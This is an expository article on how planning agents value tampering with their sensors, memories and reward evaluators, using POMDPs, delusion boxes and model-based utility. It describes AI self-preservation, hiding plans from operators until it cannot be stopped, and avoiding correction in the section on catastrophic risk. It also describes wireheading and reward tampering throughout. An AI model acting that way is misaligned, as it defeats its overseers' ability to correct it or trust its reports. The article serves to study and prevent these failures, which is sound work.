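# How planning agents should value actions that change their own observation channels

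## Agents whose actions change what they observe

A planning agent chooses an action by predicting the results of its options and comparing how good those results would be. It gets the information it needs through observation channels, such as sensors, stored memories, and reports from people or other programs. Often the agent can also change these channels, for example by wiping a lens, covering a camera, deleting a log or editing the program that scores its work. How to value such actions is a question for decision theory, epistemology and the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that collect a numerical reward.

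An agent has to decide whether to open a valve that is safe with probability 0.8 and faulty with probability 0.2. Opening it is worth +10 if it is safe and −50 if it is faulty, and leaving it shut is worth 0. A camera reports the valve as "safe" or "faulty" and is right 90% of the time in either case. Before deciding, the agent can clean the lens, which makes the camera always right. It can instead tape a picture of a safe valve over the lens, which makes the camera always report "safe", or it can leave the lens alone. How much is each of these three options worth to the agent?

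### Planning with an imperfect view

The usual way to compare risky actions is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action A is the average utility of its possible outcomes x, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(x) · U(x)

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone going for a walk must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella is better. If taking it is instead worth 4, and leaving it is worth 2 in rain and 8 in sunshine, the outcomes rank the same as before, but leaving it is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against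 4. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, so the valve problem needs numerical utilities for a good opening and a bad one.

A state is something outside the agent's control that affects the outcome, such as rain for a walker. A valve's condition is also a state for an agent deciding whether to wipe a lens, because wiping the lens does not change the valve. Both cases satisfy act-state independence, which means that the agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. When act-state independence fails, rival definitions of expected utility can lead to conflicting recommendations.

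The walker in the example never gets to look at the sky first. For agents that look, act and look again, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research to artificial intelligence. It has six parts:

- a set of states, here "valve safe" and "valve faulty";
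- a set of actions, here the three ways of treating the lens, then opening the valve or leaving it shut;
- a transition function T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- a reward function R(s,a), the immediate reward for doing a in s;
- a set of observations, here the two possible reports;
- an observation function O(o|s,a), the probability of observing o when the world is in state s and the agent has done a.

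"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state and has only its history, the full sequence of its past actions and observations. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) gives the number of possible histories after d steps as (number of actions × number of observations)^d. With three lens actions and two possible reports, there are about 60 million histories after ten steps.

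Luckily the agent can compress all this into a belief state, its probabilities over the possible states given its history. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nothing is lost: once the agent has computed its belief state properly, its past actions and observations hold no further information about where the world is now. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a and the observation o:

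b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) · Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|a,b)

The sum runs over the old states s, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The valve's state does not change when the agent adjusts the lens, so the sum equals the old probability. If the agent leaves the lens alone and the camera reports "safe", the probability that the valve is safe rises from 0.8 to (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.973.

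| What the agent does to the lens | Chance of a "safe" report if the valve is safe | Chance of a "safe" report if it is faulty | Belief that the valve is safe after a "safe" report | The same belief after a "faulty" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| Cleans it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tapes a picture over it | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | (never happens) |

The row for the tape shows why the observation function has to include the agent's action. An agent that knows it has covered the lens learns nothing from the picture, so its estimate stays at 0.8. If it had forgotten the tape, or its model left out the tape, it would use the figures for an ordinary camera and raise its estimate to 0.973 because of a photograph.

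An agent's beliefs also change when it doesn't observe something it expected. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a belief of one third for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 for each of the other two. After a second try with the same result, its belief for the easternmost square rises to 0.736, although it has seen only squares that look identical.

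A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues defend this by arguing that, in general, every action both changes the world and informs the agent: stopping to ask for directions takes time, and driving into a wall reveals a dead end. In their best-known example, which is close to the valve case, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best policy over a long run of such choices is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a margin of five.

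The listener at the doors can take more readings, but it cannot make them more accurate. Most work on POMDPs likewise treats the observation function as fixed. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the "optimal observability problem", in which a designer with a limited budget chooses what an agent will be able to tell apart. In a three-by-three grid, an agent that starts on a random square and always knows its position reaches a goal in the corner in 2.25 steps on average, and two well-placed sensors are enough to match that. The designer makes this choice before deployment, whereas in the valve problem the agent makes it during the task, with the same utilities it will use to decide about the valve.

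The model can represent a taped lens if the lens is counted as part of the world, so that a state becomes a pair such as "valve faulty, lens taped". The state has to record the tape because O(o|s,a) includes the latest action but not earlier ones, and tape stays on the lens after the action that put it there. The observation function then stays fixed while the state of the lens changes, and the agent can plan for that change as it would for any other part of the world it can affect.

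### Drawing the problem as a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of such a problem can affect which others. Its nodes are squares for the agent's decisions, circles for chance variables, and diamonds for the utility the agent tries to maximise. Solid arrows represent causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal definition, which combines the influence diagrams of decision analysis with Judea Pearl's causal models. The paper uses these diagrams, which analysts had drawn to improve their own decisions, to predict what a trained system would have reason to do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states two rules for reading the graph. First, an agent can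 have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of utility only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a utility node. Second, if every path from that variable to utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. Both rules can exclude motives but not establish them, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

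In the diagram for the valve example, the lens decision and the opening decision are squares. Arrows run from the lens decision and the valve's condition to the camera's report. Dotted arrows run to the opening decision from the report and from the lens decision, since the agent remembers what it did. The opening decision and the valve's condition have arrows to the utility diamond. The report therefore affects utility only through what the agent does about the valve. If a solid arrow also ran from the report to the diamond, a "safe" reading would itself be worth something, and the second rule would no longer apply. The agent could then have a reason to want the word "safe" on the screen for its own sake.

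Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors represent the relation between the world and the agent's observations as a separate node, which the agent's actions can affect. In their example, an agent on a small grid should push diamonds into a goal area and sees only four squares at a time. It can step on a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view. The fake diamond stays in view as the agent moves, like a small picture stuck to part of a camera lens. The program that computes the agent's reward uses this same altered view.

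### Sensor, memory and evaluator

The classical theory of rational agents largely excludes actions that change an agent's own observation channels. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency* using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he never has to think about his own brain. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is like Alexei. It sends actions and receives observations and rewards, but it cannot alter the machinery that carries them. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same stuff as everything else there, so she has no fixed input and output channels and can alter her own parts. Every physical agent is in Emmy's position. A line between agent and environment can still be useful in a model, and *Agents Over Cartesian World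 Models* bases its classification of agents on one while conceding that no such line exists in reality.

Three parts of an agent in Emmy's position need separate treatment, because an action on each disturbs a different piece of the model.

Acting on a sensor changes how an agent's observations depend on the world. A runner does this when she replaces an unreliable watch, and a robot does it when it wipes its camera. Such actions can also make observations less reliable. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

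An action on memory changes what the agent keeps of its history but leaves its sensor unchanged. A runner might write up her training diary or tear out a page, and a machine might add storage or delete its logs. Such actions are harder to handle in a POMDP than a dirty lens is. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that their planner, which works with belief states, seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world and its observations, so the expected reward is the true one. That guarantee holds only while the agent cannot tamper with its beliefs, for example by erasing an inspection record that shows a valve to be faulty.

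An action on the evaluator changes the function, program or person that scores outcomes. The runner takes such an action when she lowers her weekly target. In another hypothetical case from the reward-tampering paper, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. An agent can get the same effect less noticeably by avoiding correction. For example, an agent that wrongly gets reward for collecting rocks can take a route around the user who would have corrected it. In the valve problem, the agent might edit the scoring program so that −50 becomes 0, but the faulty valve would be just as dangerous as before.

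A single action can fall under two of these headings, since evaluators often rely on sensor data. The car's GPS trick acts on a sensor, but it raises the car's score only because whatever scores the trip uses the same receiver. Everitt and colleagues still separate the two because a reward function is much easier to test than the relation between the world and a camera image. A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so anyone can query it on any input, whereas the input to the camera relation is the state of the world.

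### When a changed observation is a fault

Ordinary actions such as turning one's head, switching on a light or walking into the next room change what an agent observes, so a change in observations does not by itself make an action suspect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of turning one's head, and they count a change as tampering only when it takes the relation between the world and the observation "beyond its intended range of variation".

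The definition has a complication, which they note themselves. If someone holds a photograph up to a camera, the camera accurately shows the photograph, and its relation to the world as a whole has not changed. To count the photograph as tampering, one has to ask how the image relates to the features that matter for the task, such as the valve's condition. Someone therefore has to specify those features and how much variation is acceptable. That is usually possible for a machine with a designer and a job, but it is less clear for a person who shuts her eyes during a horror film.

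Tampering in this sense also depends on what the designer intended, so calling a change to a channel tampering doesn't settle whether the change is rational for the agent. An agent may have excellent reasons, by its own utility function, to do what its designer would call tampering, and it may also harm itself with a change that nobody ruled out. Determining whether a change is rational for the agent requires working out the change's value.

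### The order of the questions

That calculation requires knowing what the utility function scores. The Cartesian essay lists four options: states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, and its actions. A textbook POMDP scores states and actions, so the agent gets the +10 only if the valve really is safe. An observation-based utility function might instead give the +10 for a report that the valve is safe, which would make the tape attractive. The extreme case is a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its incoming observations with ones it has chosen. Watching an agent may not reveal which kind of utility function it has because, as the essay notes, an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors acts the same with either.

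If an agent rewrites its scoring program, the old and new programs can disagree about whether the rewrite was a good idea, so the expected-utility calculation must use one of them. Once this and the preceding point are settled, we can calculate how much a clean or covered lens is worth using the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from learning something before deciding. In exceptional cases, an agent does better with less information or with altered information. For example, an examiner may mark more fairly when the candidates' names are hidden.

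## What goes wrong when utility is assigned to observations

Checking a valve directly can be difficult, so a designer might score the camera's report instead, giving the agent one point for each "safe" reading and none for a "faulty" one. With the lens as it is, the chance of a "safe" reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, so the agent expects 0.74 points per reading. Cleaning the lens raises this to 0.8, and taping the picture over it raises it to 1. The agent therefore tapes the picture over the lens, even though this doesn't make the valve any safer.

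This scoring rule also gives the wrong value for cleaning. If the valve had only a 0.2 chance of being safe, the agent would earn 0.2 points per reading with a clean lens and 0.26 with a dirty one, because a dirty lens sometimes makes a faulty valve look safe. Under this rule the agent prefers a clean lens only when it expects the valve to be safe.

Neither choice depends on a false belief. The agent remembers the tape and ranks its options correctly by its utility function. The fault is in that function, which gives value to a word on a screen regardless of what put it there.

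### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out which kinds of agent would make such a choice. Its agents follow the pattern of AIXI but can have other utility functions. According to LessWrong's *delusion box* page, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

Such an agent does not know what environment it is in. It considers every program q that might be producing its observations and gives each a prior probability ρ(q). Each new observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that still fit the history h. The agent's utility function u gives a number to each history. Its horizon function w(t,k) sets how much the agent, at time t, cares about utility at step k. The value of a history, and of taking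 action a after it, are then:

v_t(h) = w(t,|h|) · u(h) + max_a v_t(ha)

v_t(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o|ha) · v_t(hao)

Here |h| is the length of the history, and ρ(o|ha) is the probability that the agent will observe o next. The first equation adds the utility of the present step to the value of the best next action. The second averages over the observations that might follow that action. Each equation uses the other, so the agent looks ahead by alternating between the two. The state of the world affects these values only through the agent's observations, because u takes a history as its input.

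Ring and Orseau then divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the world itself, which receives an ordinary action aᵉ and returns an observation oᵉ. The delusion box applies a function d, which maps observations to observations, so the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent writes d as part of each action, which is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩ of a program for the box and an action for the inner environment. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. Taping the picture over the lens amounts to choosing a d that returns "safe" for every input.

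The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts and has to learn this by exploring. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to a box existing.

### Four agents and their reasons

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, contained in the latest observation | All steps up to a fixed distance ahead, equally | Yes |
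| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its observation, and otherwise 0 | The same as for the reward-seeker | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher for less probable histories | Only the step at a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

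The reward-seeker can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. To find out when it will do so, let p stand for P(DB) and r for the average reward it would get honestly in a world that has a box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so trying is worth at least p. If it stays honest, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so honesty is worth at most pr + (1 − p). Trying the box is certainly better once

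p > pr + 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent with an average honest reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. The figure is 91% for an agent with an average honest reward of 0.9, and 79% for the valve agent, which earns 0.74 with the ordinary camera.

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation makes every doubtful assumption in favour of honesty. It assumes that a world without a box would give the honest agent a perfect reward. If that world also gives only r, the agent switches as soon as p exceeds r, which is 50% and 90% in the first two cases. If the agent loses nothing by a failed attempt, any chance of a box is enough to make it switch. An agent that does well honestly may thus leave the box alone for a long time, but not indefinitely if it keeps learning. The threshold is below 1 whenever honest reward is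 less than perfect, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) points out that exploration can bring p as close to 1 as the agent likes.

The goal-seeker uses the box because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal has n steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps. If faking the series works with probability p, it is worth at least p × 2⁻ⁿ, while reaching the goal without the box is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If a three-step fake can replace ten steps of work, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

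A prediction-seeker values observations it can predict, and it can predict the output of a program it wrote. It could instead learn to predict the inner environment, but that takes longer. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so an ideal predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it has learned an environment q with prior probability ρ(q). If all the environments with a box together have a prior probability of 1/16, the agent makes about four mistakes before it is confident that it has one. Learning the details of a complex environment with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ could take a thousand mistakes.

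The knowledge-seeker looks for observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Output from its own program can show that a box exists, but the agent needs observations from the inner environment to learn which of the many environments with a box it is in, and the box would block those observations. This agent's utility also depends on a history of observations, but it accounts for how the agent got them, and a faked observation loses its value because the agent knows it is fake.

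This protection works only if the box cannot produce random output, as Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker values improbable observations, and any particular pattern of television static is highly improbable but reveals nothing about the world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that agents that seek entropy, a measure of unpredictability, get distracted by noise in environments that contain real randomness. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs* (2021) describes the same failure in learning systems rewarded for their own prediction errors. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the design with an agent that values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is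 in, so noise does not count as information.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The result for the reward-seeker is the most secure, since it needs only the inequality above and enough exploration. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to an ideal version that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning version would behave similarly.

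### Agents that still need to see

In experiments begun by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, rats could press a lever to send a current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard recounts that some of them chose the lever over food until they starved. The term "wireheading", used for a machine tampering with its own reward, comes from these experiments. Unlike those rats, a reward-seeker that plans far ahead would avoid starving, because starving would end the reward.

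Suppose the valve agent plans 100 readings ahead and has only one camera, which both produces its score and warns it of hazards. If it leaves the lens alone, it sees and avoids every hazard and expects 74 points. If it tapes the lens, it gets a point for each reading but has a 1% chance after each one that an unseen hazard will destroy it. Its expected total is then about 63 points, so it leaves the lens alone. If the risk is only 0.5%, the expected total with tape rises to about 79 points, and the agent tapes the lens. The agent leaves the lens alone only because of the danger. If it had a second camera to watch for hazards, it would tape the one that produces its score and collect all 100 points.

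Ring and Orseau study this restraint by putting the agent's program inside the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. The agent "dies" if its program changes into one that no longer pursues its utility. This creates a conflict for goal-seekers and prediction-seekers, because they have to replace what they see to benefit from the box, and that blinds them to threats. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If working towards the goal honestly is dangerous, it may prefer the box.

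The reward-seeker can avoid the conflict because its reward is only one part of its observation. It can overwrite that number and keep the rest. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. In the simple case they consider, the only possible programs are the reward-seeker's own and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. They also assume the observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

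An optimal reward-seeker in this situation sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there while its program survives. If the simpleton replaces the program, the reward falls to 0. The reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the original program is intact. Since the two agents also have the same horizon, their optimal behaviour is the same. The task that the reward originally stood for now affects the reward-seeker's choices only where doing it helps the agent survive.

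A survival agent needs information about threats, but it can also be too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks such an environment is likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to stay alive, but it needs new information, which an intact program does not guarantee.

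Whether the reward-seeker is equivalent to the survival agent depends on how rewards are scaled. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and a dead agent gets 0, so death is the worst possible outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward but leave death at 0, death is at least as good as any life. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that shifts of this kind can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

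*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI system whose operators can switch it off. The paper compares the system to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and, once fully grown, can take the fish. If the system expects to gain control of its reward someday, it already has a reason to keep itself running and to hide its plans until nobody can stop it. The argument assumes that the system aims at long-term reward and can plan well enough to get it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such systems.

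### The dark room

A prediction-seeker without a delusion box could get a similar result by going somewhere with nothing to see. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain and of living things in general developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of a sensation s is −log p(s|m), which is higher the less probable s is under the organism's model m of the world. Critics have objected that if this were true, organisms would find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

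*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a dialogue on this question between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that the dark-room objection confuses H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, which is lowest in a dark room, with H(s|m), the average surprise relative to the organism's model. An animal that expects a varied world will find an empty room surprising and leave it. Friston says that animals that live in caves have evolved to expect them.

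Some made-up numbers show the difference. A room that is always dark has an entropy of 0 bits, and a lit room that shows one of 16 equally likely scenes has an entropy of 4 bits. An agent might have a model that gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among the 16 scenes. For this agent, each dark moment has a surprise of about 6.6 bits and each lit scene about 4.0 bits, so it prefers the lit room.

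Thornton objects that this reply rescues the theory by making it nearly true by definition, because some model can be found to fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in view, one robot does nothing because it expects images made of blobs. Another wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model. The one that understands football recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select among such models, and that one of them will have the lowest average surprise in a given environment. Clark accepts that selection narrows the choice but doubts that it explains every important feature of a mind.

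Friston's reply deals with the dark room, but it requires the agent's expectations to serve as preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an innate aversion to dehydration as an example of a "prior belief", and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explicitly refers to "prior preferences" that keep a creature out of the dark. These expectations must also resist ordinary learning. Otherwise, an agent shut in a dark room for long enough would come to expect darkness and be content to stay.

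The reply is less helpful against a delusion box. An agent that expects bright, varied scenes will leave a dark room, but a screen showing such scenes would meet the same expectation. A defender could say that animals also expect food and water, which a screen can't provide. But the theory as stated concerns sensations of hunger and thirst, which a drug might suppress without providing food or water.

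### How to recognise the error in a design

The name of a goal is a poor guide to what an agent will pursue. A designer may call a goal "keep the valve safe" when the program checks only whether the camera's report contains the word "safe". A better guide is to look at the inputs of the utility function and imagine changing the report while the valve stays the same. If the score changes, the design assigns utility to the report itself. This becomes dangerous if the agent is able to change the report and can discover that ability. A thermostat may also respond only to its sensor reading, but it lacks this danger because it cannot plan to tamper with the sensor.

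Adding sensors makes the fault harder to exploit but does not remove it. If the valve agent needs "safe" readings from two cameras, it can tape over both. A tamper alarm that subtracts points has the same weakness if the score depends on the alarm's signal, because the agent may be able to silence the alarm.

Bad scoring can also produce strange behaviour without any tampering. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and learns to drive in circles. Its sensors work properly, and it is doing what earns the reward. To tell the two problems apart, we can ask how the agent would score with perfect sensors that it could not touch. The circling robot would score the same, while the agent with the taped camera would score lower. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025)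 treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation channel, and concludes that preventing it requires designing agents so that they cannot control their own reward signals.

Valuing observations is sometimes right. Someone who puts on a film wants to see the pictures, and it doesn't matter that the events never happened. It is a mistake when the observations are supposed to represent something else, as the camera image represents the condition of the valve. Hibbard finds this mistake in the reward-seeking agents of Ring and Orseau and in those Daniel Dewey discusses in a related argument. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

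## Assigning utility to the world through a learned model

Hibbard introduces his proposal with an example about his own dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, and his observations matter only as evidence about them.

His recipe for an artificial agent has two steps. The agent first infers a model from its history h, by choosing the program q that maximises P(h|q) · ρ(q). P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce this history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The program has internal states that the agent may never observe directly, such as the condition of a valve. The agent then calculates utility from those hidden states:

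u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q) · u_q(h,z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states, P(z|h,q) is its probability given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h,z) is the utility if that sequence is the true one. The result is still a number for each history, so it fits the planning equations used for Ring and Orseau's agents, but the number now depends on what the history implies about the world.

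Suppose the valve agent gets one point if the valve is safe, instead of one point for a "safe" report. With the ordinary camera, it has a 0.74 chance of a "safe" report, which would raise its belief that the valve is safe to 0.973, and a 0.26 chance of a "faulty" report, which would lower it to 0.308. Its expected score is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8. Taping or cleaning the lens also gives 0.8. The agent no longer has a reason to tape the lens, but it has no reason to clean it either, because it can't use the information to raise its score.

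The recipe works only if the history includes the agent's actions, such as taping the lens. Hibbard notes that an agent whose utility function did not take its actions as input could not account for its own blindness when planning.

### Why blinding itself costs the agent

Hibbard's first example gives the agent a decision that depends on a hidden state. The world consists of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change at every step:

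- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. This rule holds with probability 0.99, and the rest of the time s takes the opposite value.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent normally observes s and v, but never r. It can overwrite both observations with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box. At each step it also makes a guess, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess equals r.

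The agent has to learn all this during a training period, when a different utility function motivates it to explore. It finds that its two true-or-false observations usually run through a seven-step cycle. Two such variables have only four combinations, so there must be a third variable. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, which shows that the environment kept changing while the observations were overwritten. After training, the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" matches r in the learned model, and the agent switches to its permanent utility function.

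Hibbard proves that the agent will then leave its observations alone, and the rules of the example show how much utility it would lose by altering them. With unaltered observations, it always guesses r correctly, because r is the value of s that it saw one step earlier. Its utility is therefore 1 per step. After one blind step, it has to predict that value of s from older observations, and it is right with probability 0.99. At four of every seven blind steps, an unexpected flip of s would reverse the agent's current guess. If n is the number of such steps so far, the guess is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. This is 0.96 after seven blind steps, 0.72 after 70 and 0.51, close to chance, after 350. The agent gains nothing by altering its observations, because the false values have no effect on r.

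In Hibbard's second example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent can normally see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. Three predictions in four are certain to be right and the fourth is right half the time, so the agent averages 0.875. If it blinds itself, the average falls to 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, by contrast, could write its own prediction onto the sensor and score 1 every time.

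### When nothing protects the sensor

Hibbard himself notes an exception, which is that further observation has no value in a deterministic world the agent has already learned, because the agent can predict everything without looking. If the rule for s in the first example always held, the agent would guess r correctly however long it was blind. It would then be indifferent to whether it could see, so even a trivial benefit, such as saving the camera's electricity, would lead it to switch the camera off.

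The protection also weakens as the world becomes more predictable. If the rule held with probability 0.9999, the expected loss from a single blind step would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01. A model-based agent therefore guards its sensors more strongly the faster its knowledge goes out of date, and only where that knowledge affects what it does.

Switching off the camera is harmless if the agent's model is right, but a blind agent will not find out if the model is wrong or the world changes. Hibbard's first step makes this worse, because the agent keeps only the most probable program and discards the alternatives that would have given it a reason to check. He suggests that a real-world agent should keep learning after its training period by mixing the exploratory utility function with the permanent one. The exploratory part then protects the sensor, and the designer has to decide how much weight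 to give it.

### Tampering with the input to a reward function

Hibbard argues from two examples and offers no general theorem. Everitt and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent has no reason to tamper at all. They write the observation at time t as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the features that matter for the task, and Θ_t is the current setting of the observation channel, such as "lens clear" or "lens taped". The reward function receives observations and never sees S_t itself. Tampering now means moving Θ_t outside its intended range. The notation separates two ways to get a better observation, which are to improve the state and to change the setting. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the setting and the observation to the reward, so an ordinary reward-maximiser may have a reason to tamper.

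Their grid with the fake diamonds shows this happening. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. Each visit to the diamond tile puts a fake diamond in one more of the four visible squares, and a fifth visit clears them all. The grid has one real diamond, which the agent can push into the goal area by stepping up and then right. But the agent gets the most reward by visiting the diamond tile until its view is full of diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

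### Rewarding histories or beliefs

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the function could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, so an agent that visited the diamond tile would get none. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function always exists if some deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions from the history, reliably does the task. They concede that this is of little practical use. A designer who knew the right policy could program it directly, and the point of a reward is to let the agent find a good policy. The designer needs a function that detects success from a long history, part of which the agent may have falsified.

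The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The agent already summarises its history in a belief state to plan, and the reward function can take this state as input. An agent that remembers visiting the diamond tile will not believe that the diamonds it put there are real, so it gets no reward for them. This works in the grid because the agent's view is accurate at the start and the agent can clear it later. Tracking the real diamond's location therefore helps a model predict future observations.

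| | History-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward function | All past actions and observations | The agent's current belief state |
| Main assumption | A deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task | The belief state represents progress on the task, and the reward function interprets it correctly |
| Main difficulty | Recognising success in a long and possibly falsified record | Reading the agent's internal representation |

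A belief state contains only information from the history, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted the history. The guarantee for belief-based rewards also requires a fixed reward function and an agent that plans as if it will keep its current predictive model, since changing the model could change what its belief states mean. Finally, the model must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

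### Reward as evidence

Both remedies require someone to write down what counts as success, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the convenience of a reward signal. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an assumed true utility function u*, which it does not know. If nobody has interfered with the sensor, a reward of r in state s means that u*(s) = r.

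This change is not enough to stop tampering. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, a neutral position has a utility of 0, and the agent thinks that losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. If it fixes its reward sensor at 1 and loses on purpose, it will receive a reward of 1 and conclude that losing is good. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that whenever an agent updates in this way, its expected utility after a reward of r is r, so it ranks its actions exactly as a reward-maximiser would.

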